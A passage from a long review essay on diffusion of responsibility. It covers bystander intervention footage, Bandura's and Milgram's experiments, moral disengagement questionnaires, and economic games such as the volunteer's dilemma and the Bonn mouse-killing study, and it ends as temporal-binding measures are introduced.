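Earlier studies had reported lower rates. In one study of police files on assaults, at least one bystander had tried to mediate in 10.8% of cases, and in another, at least one had intervened in 73.8%. Observers in bars had recorded calming interventions in 26% to 40% of incidents. Philpot and colleagues argue that files and observers miss much of what happens in a chaotic fight. This is plausible, but their own definition of intervention is also broad, since an open-handed gesture is enough to count. The footage had no sound, though, so they could not count shouts telling the attacker to stop.

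A more serious problem is that many of the bystanders may have been friends of the people fighting. Someone who drags a drunken friend away from an argument counts as a bystander who intervened, but this is weak evidence of what strangers would do. Friendship could also explain the result for group size. When people go out in large groups, more of their friends are there with a reason to step in, so the larger number of bystanders may not itself have caused the higher rate of help.

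### Individual bystanders on camera

Philpot and colleagues measured how often at least one bystander helped, and stated that they had not tested whether individuals are less likely to help when others are present. Boing Boing's *You will be helped!* (2020) nevertheless told readers that research in real-world situations "fails to replicate" the bystander effect.

Several of the same researchers did test this with other footage. In *Social relations and presence of others predict bystander intervention*, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2019) examined 81 assaults in central Copenhagen that the police had on file. They coded the behaviour of 764 bystanders, including those who intervened and a random sample of those at the same incidents who didn't, weighted to represent all the non-interveners. Because the situations were violent, they predicted that each bystander would be more likely to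 intervene when more people were present. Instead, each person was less likely to intervene as the number of bystanders rose, as in the classic experiments, even though someone intervened in 85% of the assaults.

Whether a bystander intervened depended more on whether they knew someone in the conflict than on how many people were present. The study's main measure of intervention included threats, blows and other acts that escalated the conflict, and nearly a third of the interveners committed such acts.

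Diffusion of responsibility may not be why the individual rate falls. Only a few people can get between two fighters, and after someone has pulled them apart there may be nothing left for the others to do. If every fight attracted three peacemakers, the individual rate would be 50% among 6 bystanders and 15% among 20, even if everyone felt equally responsible. The researchers considered how crowded each scene was and how close each bystander stood, but this does not rule out the alternative explanation.

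Liebst and colleagues cite a camera study of the aftermath of shop robberies and similar crimes, which found a weak effect in the opposite direction, with bystanders slightly more likely to help when more people were there. The robbers had already left, so helping was less risky. Lindegaard, Liebst and colleagues (2022), in *Does Danger Level Affect Bystander Intervention in Real-Life Conflicts?*, analysed 80 conflicts and found that bystanders were 19 times more likely to intervene when there was danger. (Levine (2025), in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, cites the study as evidence that danger makes no difference, which contradicts the 2022 abstract.) The 2022 finding supports the idea that danger prompts people to act. It does not establish the meta-analysis's claim that danger weakens the influence of other bystanders, which the Copenhagen results give some reason to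 doubt.

### How both results can be true

The experiments and the footage are compatible because they mostly measure different things. The conflicts that Philpot and colleagues studied had about 16 bystanders on average, and fewer than 4 of them intervened, yet nine in ten conflicts had at least one helper. If 16 people acted independently, each would need only a 14% chance of intervening for there to be a 91% chance that at least one did. That is far below the 75% of people who helped when alone in the experiments.

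A street fight is also easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent, and the other people on the street have not been told to ignore it. The conflicts lasted more than three minutes on average, which gave hesitant bystanders time to step in. The 91% rate covers help given at any point before a conflict ended, so it does not show that help came quickly. In the seizure experiment, delay was the main drawback of a larger group.

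The footage cannot settle whether the presence of others causes people to hold back, because nobody assigned the bystanders to crowds of different sizes. It also doesn't show how responsible anyone felt. A man who stands at the edge of a fight may think it is none of his business, feel fully responsible but fear getting hurt, or believe that the people already holding the attacker need no help. He could also be calling the police, which might look just as passive on a silent recording. People who step in may feel responsible for the victim, or may only want to get a friend home.

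Surveys such as the one by Nardi-Rodríguez and colleagues ask people how responsible they feel but present no real emergency. Virtual reality may be a compromise, because researchers can vary the size of a crowd around a simulated attack and question participants afterwards. A project listed in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, combines such experiments with a large collection of security footage to find out what makes bystanders help.

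## Bandura's shock experiment and the questionnaires that followed

Bystander research concerns people who fail to help. In the 1970s, the psychologist Albert Bandura tested whether sharing responsibility also makes people more willing to do harm. He later developed his theory of moral disengagement and a questionnaire based on it.

### The 1975 experiment

In *Disinhibition of Aggression Through Diffusion of Responsibility and Dehumanization of Victims* (1975), Bandura, Underwood and Fromson asked participants to supervise a group solving problems. Participants thought the study tested whether punishment by electric shock improves decisions. On ten occasions, they could choose how strong a shock to give the group for performing badly. Some participants set the shock alone, and others set it jointly. Nobody received a shock, but the participants didn't know this.

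Before they started, participants overheard the researchers talking about the people they were about to punish, apparently because someone had left a microphone on. According to Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, some participants heard the group called perceptive and understanding, others heard it called "an animalistic, rotten bunch", and the rest heard nothing about its character. The animal comparison was meant to produce dehumanization, the denial that people have human qualities.

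Both changes had the effect Bandura expected. Participants chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility and when they had heard the people receiving the shocks described as animals. The description had the larger effect. Bandura later published a graph of the averages, which lie between about 2 and 7 on the shock scale for all six combinations of responsibility and description.

Sharing responsibility also seems to have mattered more for some victims than for others. Participants who had heard the victims described favourably gave weak shocks whether they acted alone or jointly. According to Webber, the harsher treatment of dehumanized groups was most marked when participants shared responsibility. Sharing a decision may therefore have little effect on people unless they already have a reason to punish someone.

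The researchers also varied whether the punishment worked. For some participants, the group's decisions usually improved after a shock, and for others they usually didn't. When punishment failed, participants gave much stronger shocks to the dehumanized group. Bandura thought they took the failure as further proof that these people deserved to be shocked. Participants may instead have thought a stronger shock would work better, but that would not explain why they escalated so sharply with the dehumanized group in particular.

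Participants' comments fit Bandura's explanation. Those who acted alone and had heard a favourable description rarely made excuses, and all disapproved of the punishment. Those who jointly punished a dehumanized group often justified it, and people who made excuses gave stronger shocks. But people who have just given a strong shock have a motive to look for an excuse, so the harsh treatment may have caused the excuses. Making an excuse is also different from rating how responsible one feels.

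Even the difference between individual and joint decisions has more than one explanation. A person who decides jointly can share the blame, but also has less control over the result. Suppose a team of three gives the average of the shocks its members choose, and two members choose level 3. A third member who wants the team to give level 5 has to choose level 9. That choice would look much more aggressive than a choice of 5 by someone acting alone, even though both people want the same shock and may feel equally responsible for it.

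Edward Diener and several colleagues published a similar experiment in the same year. The 64 students they studied were more aggressive when the researchers altered who was responsible. This supports the general idea that responsibility restrains aggression, but altering responsibility doesn't necessarily mean sharing it. It could also mean telling people that someone else will answer for the consequences. Bandura cites the experiment for a different finding, that people behave more cruelly when an assault has a harmless-sounding name.

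### Separating presence, anonymity and responsibility

People in a group have company, are often harder to identify, and can share the blame. Any of these could make them more aggressive. Philip Zimbardo examined the first two in 1969, in experiments in which women gave electric shocks, half of them anonymously. Anonymity led women in groups to give longer shocks, but led women who were alone to give shorter ones. He tested the groups and the lone women in separate experiments, so their levels of aggression can't be compared directly.

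The most thorough attempt to separate all three took place in Seattle on Halloween. Diener, Beaman and colleagues (1976), in *Effects of Deindividuation Variables on Stealing Among Halloween Trick-or-Treaters*, secretly observed 1,352 children. A woman told each child to take one piece of candy, then left the room, where a bowl of coins stood near the candy. In some homes, she first asked the children for their names and addresses, while in others they stayed anonymous in their costumes. She also told some groups that she would hold the smallest child responsible if any extra candy was missing. The researchers picked the smallest child because the others could most easily make that child a scapegoat.

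The table leaves out children who had an adult in the room with them, since few of them stole.

| How the children came | Who gave a name and address | Smallest child made responsible | Children | Took extra candy or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | The child | No | 40 | 7.5% |
| Alone | Nobody | No | 42 | 21.4% |
| In a group | Everyone | No | 384 | 20.8% |
| In a group | Nobody | No | 297 | 57.2% |
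| In a group | Everyone | Yes | 57 | 10.5% |
| In a group | Only the smallest child | Yes | 139 | 27.3% |
| In a group | Nobody | Yes | 80 | 80.0% |

Children were more likely to steal when they were in a group or anonymous, and much more likely when they were both. Anonymity raised the rate of stealing by about 14 percentage points among children who were alone and by about 36 points among those in groups.

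Part of the group effect was imitation, because most groups followed whichever child went to the bowls first. But the first child had nobody to copy and still stole more often than a child who came alone. Among anonymous children, 57.7% of those who went first in a group stole, compared with 21.4% of those who came alone. The company of other children may have caused this difference, but the researchers did not decide who came alone and who came in a group, and children who go out with friends may be older or bolder.

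When one child was made responsible, the rate of stealing rose from 57.2% to 80% in anonymous groups and fell from 20.8% to 10.5% in groups where everyone had given a name. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the fall, so it could be due to chance. Such a test also treats the children as independent, but they tended to copy each other, so the evidence for both changes is weaker than the number of children suggests.

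To explain the pattern, Diener and colleagues suggested that children whose names the woman knew may not have wanted to get a friend or a younger sibling into trouble, while anonymous children may have realised that she could not catch even the child she had put in charge. If so, the children were responding to the risk of punishment, and their sense of responsibility, which nobody asked them about, may have had little to do with it.

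The study therefore separates the effect of anonymity from that of being in a group fairly well, but it isolates shared responsibility much less well. It made one child responsible instead of spreading responsibility over the group, and the announcement also reminded everyone that taking extra candy was wrong. Stealing candy from a stranger is also much milder than giving someone a painful shock.

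### The theory of moral disengagement

Bandura wanted to explain how people with ordinary moral standards can take part in atrocities. In his theory, people learn standards as they grow up and then judge themselves by them. They usually avoid cruelty because they expect to condemn themselves for it. But people can avoid this self-condemnation without giving up their standards. A soldier, for example, may still believe that killing is wrong but think that killing in this war is a duty.

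Bandura's theory has eight mechanisms, which work at four different points:

- **The conduct itself.** People find a moral justification for it, give it a harmless name, or compare it with something worse.
- **Their own part in it.** They displace responsibility onto an authority or diffuse it among a group.
- **The effects.** They ignore, minimise or distort the harm.
- **The victims.** They dehumanize them or blame them for what happened.

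Diffusion and displacement are only two of the eight mechanisms, and Bandura did not consider them the strongest. He thought the mechanisms that redefine the conduct were the most powerful when combined, because they can turn self-blame into pride. Someone who considers an attack noble, for example, does not need to share the blame for it.

Bandura describes three ways responsibility can become diffused. Work can be divided into small jobs that each seem harmless, a group can make the decision together, or many people can carry out the act at once. These don't necessarily feel the same. Someone who votes for a harmful policy has thought about the policy as a whole, while someone who does one small part of a job may think only about doing it well. The 1975 experiment tested a joint decision, so it provides no direct evidence about divided work.

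Bandura illustrated divided work with the story of a prison guard who helped execute 126 people by gas. The guard's only task was to strap the prisoner's legs to the chair. "I never pulled the trigger," he said. At first he thought about the executions after he got home, but eventually they became just another job. Bandura believed that moral disengagement usually develops gradually like this, as people get used to milder acts and move on to worse ones. An experiment lasting about an hour can hardly test this part of the theory.

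### Milgram and the evidence for displacement

Bandura's own experiment tested diffusion but not displacement, for which he relied on other people's work, mainly Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments and a 1977 publication by Diener.

Milgram began his experiments at Yale University in 1961. *The Psychology of Evil* (Björkqvist, 2023) describes the procedure. Men who had answered a newspaper advertisement believed they were helping with a study of learning. Each had to give another man a shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 volts each time. The other man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on, using up to four set phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice". In the baseline version, every participant went to at least 300 volts, and 65% went all the way to 450.

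Milgram explained the result by proposing an "agentic state", in which a person sees himself as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feels responsible for what he does. The idea is close to displacement of responsibility, but Milgram also claimed that people enter a distinct state of mind when they submit to an authority.

Milgram's experiments provide strong evidence that many people will obey a harmful order, but much weaker evidence about why. According to Bandura, Milgram both ordered participants to continue and told them that he took full responsibility for the consequences. To test displacement of responsibility, an experiment would have to give some participants the order without the promise. The voltages also show only what people did, not how responsible they felt. Caspar and colleagues later measured felt responsibility under orders more directly.

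Milgram's variations have the same problem. 92.5% of participants continued to the end when somebody else pressed the switches, but only 30% did when they had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. A person who doesn't press the switch may well feel less responsible, but is also less directly involved in causing pain. Bandura treated the visibility of suffering as a separate influence. He cited a 1970 study by Tilker as evidence that even a strong sense of personal responsibility does little to restrain people who can't see the harm they cause.

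Some psychologists reject the agentic state altogether. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* proposes instead that people do terrible things because they identify with the authority and believe in its cause. On this view, Milgram's participants may have continued because they thought they were contributing to valuable research. That would be closer to moral justification than to displacement, and participants could have obeyed while accepting full responsibility.

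Outside the laboratory, authorities rarely say they will take the blame. Bandura argued that they prefer to hint at what they want, avoid asking questions, and blame their subordinates if the harm comes to light. An employee who relies on such a hint may feel less responsible even though no superior has accepted responsibility. Milgram's experimenter accepted it openly, so Milgram's results don't show whether a hint would have the same effect.

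### Questionnaires and the execution staff

Most later research on moral disengagement has measured people's attitudes instead of changing their situation. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) introduced the questionnaire that became standard. People say how far they agree with 32 statements, four for each mechanism. One is that children who get mistreated have usually done something to deserve it.

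Children with higher scores were more aggressive, felt less guilty about it and were less inclined to make amends. Webber describes two later studies that found a similar link with bullying. One used other children's reports as well as the bullies' own, so the link is less likely to reflect only how people fill in questionnaires.

However, the total score gives little information about responsibility. People who agree with the statements about one mechanism tend to agree with those about the others, and researchers usually treat the answers as a single scale. A child might get a high score mainly by blaming victims, without claiming that responsibility is shared or belongs to someone in charge.

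In 2005, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo published a questionnaire study of staff at three maximum-security prisons in the southern United States. Some belonged to the teams that carry out executions. Others, such as counsellors and priests, supported the prisoners and families, and a third group were guards who had nothing to do with executions. Dividing the work can let each person think of his own part as minor, as with the guard who strapped the prisoners' legs.

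The execution teams scored highest on several mechanisms. They were the most likely to justify the death penalty on moral, social and economic grounds, to deny personal responsibility and to dehumanize the prisoners. The support staff rejected such views most strongly, followed by the guards who were not involved.

Bandura's theory predicts this, but a one-time survey can't show whether the role changed the people in it. Guards who already thought the prisoners deserved to die may have been more willing to join an execution team, and people with doubts may have left. People drawn to counselling prisoners probably also viewed them differently from the start. To find out, researchers would have to question people before and after they took up their roles. Even then, staff whose attitudes were about to change anyway might be more likely to join, and only random assignment would rule that out.

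If the role does change people, the change may also come after the harm. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* describes the sociologist Luft's argument, based on research on the Rwandan genocide and the Holocaust, that dehumanizing language can follow violence and help perpetrators cope with guilt. The execution teams' answers might likewise reflect an effort to cope with what they had done. In that case, their moral disengagement would be real but would not explain why they took part in their first execution.

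The scores also depend on the situation people have in mind. *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* reports an experiment in which the same participants responded to several bullying situations. They blamed an unpleasant victim more than a likable one, by about one standard deviation of the differences between each person's two answers. The corresponding difference in dehumanization was only about 0.3 standard deviations. So a high score may not reflect a stable trait. Execution staff and ordinary guards may have answered differently partly because they were thinking about different prisoners and tasks.

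### Replications and substitutes

Researchers have tested the 1975 experiment's findings on dehumanization much more often than those on responsibility. Their results suggest that the original description was a poor test of dehumanization, since "animalistic" denies people's humanity but "rotten" only expresses dislike. The favourable description has a similar problem, because "perceptive and understanding" is a compliment as well as a description of human qualities. Participants may have punished the group harshly because they thought it was unpleasant, without seeing its members as less than human.

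*Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) reports six preregistered studies. In the first, people who rated violent criminals as less refined, rational, moral and civilized wanted harsher punishments for them. All four traits are desirable as well as human, so the result could reflect a low opinion of the criminals' character rather than dehumanization. When the researchers added traits that are human but undesirable, such as arrogance and bitterness, whether the traits were desirable explained the punishments better than whether they were human.

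However, *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) pooled earlier studies with a total of 128,022 participants and found that dehumanization predicted support for violence even after accounting for dislike. An experiment in the same paper, with 753 Americans, suggested that dehumanization can increase such support. These findings may be compatible with those of Brennan and colleagues, who studied ratings of character rather than open denial of a group's humanity. Supporting violence in a survey is also very different from giving someone a shock.

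Webber had participants kill insects so that he could observe harmful behaviour directly. In some experiments he made the insects seem more human, and in another he used a dehumanizing description. People killed more when the insects seemed less human, and felt less guilty about it. Webber did not vary whether participants shared responsibility, so the experiments can't show whether diffusion makes people kill more.

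Webber's summary of the research includes no direct replication of the 1975 experiment. The Halloween study is related, but its results for responsibility went in both directions. The claim that people give stronger shocks when they share the decision therefore rests largely on the original experiment. It may well be correct, but there is no good estimate of the size of the effect.

Researchers have done more follow-up studies on obedience. According to Björkqvist, they have repeated Milgram's procedure in several cultures, and most reached similar conclusions. In a small version for BBC television in 2009, nine of twelve participants continued to the end. With so few people, the true rate could be below 50% or above 90%. These repetitions show that obedience was not limited to Milgram's participants, but they don't establish that displacement of responsibility caused it.

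Such experiments are now rare for much the same reasons as direct replications of the seizure experiment. They raise ethical problems, and too many people know about the originals. Björkqvist notes that most of the classic studies of this kind would be impossible today. Participants can't properly consent to an experiment if researchers hide its purpose from them. Some researchers now use real shocks. In *Only giving orders?*, which used them, no participant withdrew and none reported distress afterwards.

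## Group decisions in economic games with real stakes

Economists who study group decisions usually don't deceive their participants. They explain the rules, pay people according to their choices and fill every group with real participants. In many older experiments, participants could suspect a trick, and the other group members were often actors or recordings. The economists' approach avoids both problems and lets researchers compare behaviour with exact predictions.

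### The volunteer's dilemma

In the volunteer's dilemma, each of N people gains a benefit b only if at least one of them pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. Suppose several flatmates have a broken boiler, and someone has to stay home to let the plumber in. Each would rather stay home than go without hot water, but would most like someone else to do it.

The flatmates do best if exactly one of them stays at home. Once they have agreed who it will be, no one can do better by changing only their own choice, which game theorists call an equilibrium. There is one such equilibrium for each possible volunteer. But strangers who choose at the same moment, without talking, have no way to agree on one, so the usual prediction for them is the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone volunteers with the same probability p.

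A volunteer gets b − c for certain. Someone who doesn't volunteer gets b if at least one of the other N − 1 people does, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). People will leave their choice to chance only if both options are equally good:

b − c = b[1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

This simplifies to c/b = (1 − p)^(N−1), and hence:

p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)^N, which gives:

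chance of no volunteer = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the results when volunteering costs a fifth of the benefit (c/b = 0.2).

| Group size | Chance that a given person volunteers | Chance that nobody volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Here, the chance that a given person volunteers and the chance that anyone in the group does both fall as the group grows. People are indifferent between volunteering and not volunteering only if the chance that none of the others volunteers equals c/b, or 20%, whatever the size of the group. In a pair, each person is very likely to volunteer, so the chance that nobody does is much lower than 20%. That chance approaches 20% in a huge group, where each person almost never volunteers.

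The model does not include responsibility. People in a group of ten may feel exactly as responsible as people in a pair and still volunteer less, because somebody else is more likely to do the job for them. A lower individual rate of volunteering in larger groups is therefore not, by itself, evidence of diffusion of responsibility.

### Laboratory tests

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested both predictions with groups of 2 to 12 people. As predicted, people in larger groups volunteered less often. Larger groups had also been predicted to end up without a volunteer more often, but they did so less often.

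*Application*, a reanalysis of the same data, fitted a statistical model to the participants' choices. The table compares the volunteer rates from that model with those in the symmetric equilibrium. The equilibrium predictions differ slightly from those above because participants still received a fifth of the full benefit when nobody volunteered. The chances that nobody volunteers are calculated from the individual rates.

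| Group size | Individual rate, equilibrium | Individual rate, fitted | Nobody volunteers, equilibrium | Nobody volunteers, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

The fitted model assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't, especially when the two are almost equally good. This pulls everyone's volunteer rate towards 50%. In a group of twelve, each person therefore volunteers somewhat more often than the equilibrium predicts, and together these small increases make it much more likely that someone does. The "noise" may partly reflect differences in how much people like volunteering, rather than mistakes. Some people volunteered far more than others, and Goeree and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which the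 pleasure of volunteering varies from person to person.

Participants in that experiment played the game 20 times, so they could learn what to expect. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play it only once, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of 3, and between 20% and 23% did in the larger groups. At the higher cost, the rates did not fall steadily as groups grew: they were 20%, 11%, 23% and 18%. All 16 groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, compared with 67% of the groups of 3 at the lower cost and 41% at the higher.

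In equilibrium, each person in a group of about 100 at the lower cost has less than a 1% chance of volunteering, and the group has about a 50% chance of having no volunteer. In the experiment, 21% volunteered, so about 20 people each paid €5 for something that one of them could have provided alone. The experiment had only one group of this size at each cost, but the volunteer rate comes from about 100 separate decisions, and even a 10% rate would almost guarantee a volunteer.

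In these experiments, everyone had to choose at once. When people can wait to see whether someone else volunteers, they often do. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but roughly two thirds of those did so only in the last moments. In the seizure experiment, too, the presence of others mainly delayed help. In the volunteer experiment, the delay arose even though there was no emergency and no doubt about what needed doing.

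### Killing mice for money

A volunteer can secure the good outcome for everyone, but in some groups a single member can cause harm that nobody can prevent alone. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) studied this situation in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, with 252 people, mostly students, in Bonn.

Each participant could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice dying in gas. The killings were real. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.

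In one version, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the other, eight people decided at the same time about eight mice. Anyone who agreed to the killing received €10 whatever the others did, and if at least one person agreed, all eight mice died. One person's choice therefore affected whether the mice died only if the other seven all refused. Falk and colleagues compare this to a firing squad, in which each member knows that the prisoner will probably die whether or not they shoot.

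Of those who decided alone, 46.0% chose the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 25 percentage points. If people value eight mice more than one, the experiment understates the effect of being less pivotal, because those in groups had more to lose.

All of the mice in the group version died, while more than half of those in the individual version survived. This contrast comes mostly from the rule that one person choosing the money was enough to kill a group's mice, and has little to do with the change in people's behaviour. Even if only 46% of group members had chosen the money, the chance of all eight people in a group refusing would have been 0.54^8, or less than 1%, so nearly all the mice would still have died.

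#### Beliefs about being pivotal

After choosing, group members estimated the chance that the other seven had all refused the money, which would have made their own choice pivotal. Those who gave lower estimates were much more likely to have chosen the money (rank correlation −0.54). This makes sense for someone who cares only about consequences. If such a person believes there is a 10% chance of being pivotal, giving up €10 gives a 10% chance of saving the mice, which is worthwhile only if the mice's lives are worth more than €100 to that person.

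Most participants greatly overestimated their chance of being pivotal. About half put it at 10% or more, but given how often people refused, it was about 0.2%. More accurate beliefs would probably have led to more killing. But some people did not base their decision on this chance at all, since 17.9% of those who were certain they were not pivotal still refused the money.

The correlation does not prove that beliefs drive choices. People who have just agreed to a killing have a reason to say that the others would have done it anyway, and kind people may expect others to be kind. Falk and colleagues partly addressed the first problem in a second experiment by asking 87 outsiders to predict the chance of being pivotal. The outsiders' average estimate was close to that of the decision-makers, so self-serving excuses probably did not distort the average much. The decision-makers may still have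 assumed that others would choose as they did.

#### The charity version

That second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. People deciding alone could keep €10 or have €15 donated. In groups of eight, the charity received €120 only if everyone gave up their €10. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups (p = 0.004). The same researchers thus replicated their result with a different moral choice.

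Participants then unexpectedly faced the same decision again, after learning whether their group's donation had survived, and no group's had. The share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups and by less than one point among people deciding alone. This is better evidence that beliefs matter, because the news changed what people could expect. But they also learned that somebody in their group had been selfish, and some may have chosen the money out of resentment.

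In another version, the eight members of each group chose one after another, knowing what earlier members had chosen. Those who chose first kept the money 43.3% of the time, not significantly more than people deciding alone. Once somebody had kept it and so destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who chose later kept it too. When the groups repeated the task, 76.7% of those who chose first kept the money, so going first no longer did much to restrain people who had seen the donation fail.

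Falk and colleagues use the term "replacement logic" for the excuse that if I don't do it, someone else will. They quote Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of the energy company Enron, who said that the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused to take part in its fraud, but that this did not excuse him. A person can accept full responsibility and still act on the belief that refusing would achieve nothing. The experiments measured that belief, which is different from felt responsibility.

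### Sharing or delegating an unfair choice

In a dictator game, one person divides some money and the other has to accept the result. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, let dictators choose between $5 for each person and an unequal split of $6 for the dictator and $1 for the recipient. About 26% of those who decided alone chose the unequal split. In another version, two dictators shared the decision. If both chose the unequal split, they got $6 each and the recipient got $1. If either chose the equal split, all three got $5. In this version, 65% of the dictators chose the unequal split. With only about 20 dictators in each version, the true difference could be anywhere from about 10 to 68 percentage points.

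A drop in felt responsibility is a more natural explanation for this result than being less pivotal, which better explains the killing of the mice. In the mouse experiment, a person who refused to kill gave up €10 for certain, and probably for nothing. In the shared dictator game, a dictator whose partner chooses the equal split gets $5 either way, so the choice has no effect. If the partner chooses the unequal split, the dictator faces the same trade as someone deciding alone, an extra dollar against four dollars for the recipient, except that the partner also gains a dollar. Dictators may feel less responsible because each can choose the unequal split and leave it to the other to prevent it, but the choices alone cannot confirm this.

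Either dictator could block the unfair outcome, just as either reviewer can block a match at the stadium entrance, but a veto protects people only if its holders are willing to use it. If 65% of dictators choose the unequal split, about 42% of pairs will impose it (0.65 × 0.65), compared with 26% of people deciding alone. On these figures, adding a second person with a veto made the recipient worse off, though the sample is too small to be sure.

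Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied delegation. A dictator could give himself, a second player and two recipients 5 points each, or give himself and the second player 9 points each and the recipients 1 each. He could also delegate the choice to the second player. Afterwards, a recipient could pay to reduce the others' earnings. Recipients punished mainly the dictator when he chose the unfair division himself, but mainly the second player when the dictator delegated and the second player chose it.

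Dictators also delegated more often when recipients could punish them. This suggests that many wanted to avoid blame from others, whether or not delegating made them feel less responsible. These dictators passed the blame down to the person they had put in charge, which is the reverse of displacement as Bandura described it.

### Who could have prevented the outcome

Diffusion of responsibility has a different meaning in formal work on group decisions. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) count a person as responsible for an outcome if they could at some point have prevented it, whatever the others did. Diffusion occurs when two or more people are responsible for the same outcome.

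Their main example is lawmaking in the United States. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

Naumov and Tao prove that a two-person decision can avoid diffusion of responsibility only if one of the two is a dictator, someone who can bring about any possible outcome regardless of what the other does. With more people, the procedure must be an "elected dictatorship", in which the earlier steps always lead to one person who can choose freely among all the outcomes. The reason, roughly, is that the last person with a real choice could have prevented whatever happened. If someone earlier could also have ruled that outcome out, both are responsible. To avoid this, the earlier steps must leave every outcome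 open and settle only who makes the final choice.

Avoiding diffusion requires a dictator, but having one is not enough. In the example, Congress is a dictator because it can kill any bill at the start and override any veto, yet diffusion still occurs.

The theorems apply only when people act in turn and know what has happened before. A majority vote by secret paper ballot can avoid diffusion without a dictator. If three people vote this way, none of them can prevent a majority decision alone, so by this definition nobody is responsible for it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) examines cases where nobody is responsible, the opposite of diffusion, and proves that, among the procedures it covers, only elected dictatorships always leave somebody responsible.

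Such definitions concern power, not feelings. Under this one, nobody in a group of eight in the mouse experiment would be responsible, not even someone who alone chose the money, because no member could have guaranteed that the mice would live. Few people would accept that as a description of guilt. Diffusion in this sense is also not always a defect. If two reviewers check a match in turn and either can refuse it, both are responsible for a wrongful approval. Naumov and Tao consider such overlap generally undesirable because it obscures who is accountable, but the purpose of human redundancy is to give two people the power to prevent the same mistake.

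### From games to paid work

In most of these games, people only choose between sums of money, or between money and a good cause. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2025) studies the volunteer's dilemma in an ordinary online job. Workers on a German platform received €0.90 for rating 30 comments from an internet forum, partly to identify hate speech. They could then volunteer to rate another 30. If at least one person in a team did so, every member received another €0.90.

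The 1,754 workers in this part of the study belonged to teams of 3, 30 or 300. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, with no significant difference between team sizes, and a second experiment with 2,733 participants had the same result. Most workers had noticed the size of their team, as 93% recalled it correctly. The extra work was also a burden. When workers' pay depended only on their own choice, 68.4% accepted the second task for a bonus, but only 27.1% did it without one.

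Workers who thought a teammate was more likely to volunteer were also more likely to volunteer. In the standard model, that belief is a reason not to volunteer. Hillenbrand and colleagues suggest that people want to match what they expect their colleagues to do and don't want to seem lazy, although they note that something else could influence both the beliefs and the choices. If they are right, confidence in their colleagues could make people work more. Participants in the mouse experiment also tended to behave well when they expected others to.

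Hillenbrand and colleagues also suspected that team size matters less when the work has a purpose. In an experiment with 338 people, they told some that researchers would use the extra ratings and others that nobody would. When the work was useful, 72.7% volunteered in teams of 3 and 64.1% in teams of 30, a difference that was not significant. When it was useless, the rates were 71.9% and 55.1%, a significant difference. But a significant result in only one condition does not show that the conditions differ. The drop was about 8 percentage points larger for useless work, with a margin of error of about 20 points if the conditions were of similar size. Purpose may explain why these workers ignored the size of their team, but the evidence is weak.

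Economic games provide real consequences and larger samples than the classic experiments. They also show how much depends on the rule that turns individual choices into an outcome. But they leave out most features of a job. Nobody had hired the students in Bonn to protect the mice, and they collected their money in sealed envelopes so that nobody would know what they had chosen. An employee who approves something harmful may have to explain it to a manager and may lose a promotion over it. Someone who performs the same check every day can also learn how rarely it matters and how reliable a colleague is, whereas most of these participants decided only once or twice.

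The experimenters also tell players exactly what is at stake and what each option will do. A reviewer who is willing to stop a wrong match must first notice that it is wrong, and none of these experiments tested whether people notice such errors.

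## Perceived time, ratings and brain recordings when people act under orders

Milgram's experiments did not show how responsible people feel while obeying a harmful order. Their answers afterwards may be unreliable, because anyone who has just hurt a stranger has a motive to blame the person who gave the order. Since 2016, the psychologist Emilie Caspar and colleagues have combined ratings with two measures that are harder to fake: the perceived time between an action and its result, and the brain's response to that result.

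### Measuring temporal binding

In a typical trial, the participant presses a key, hears a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds (ms) later, and estimates the delay. Participants believe the delay can be anything up to a second. If the tone comes after 500 ms and the participant estimates 400 ms, the binding is 100 ms. The three delays occur equally often, so the true average is 500 ms.

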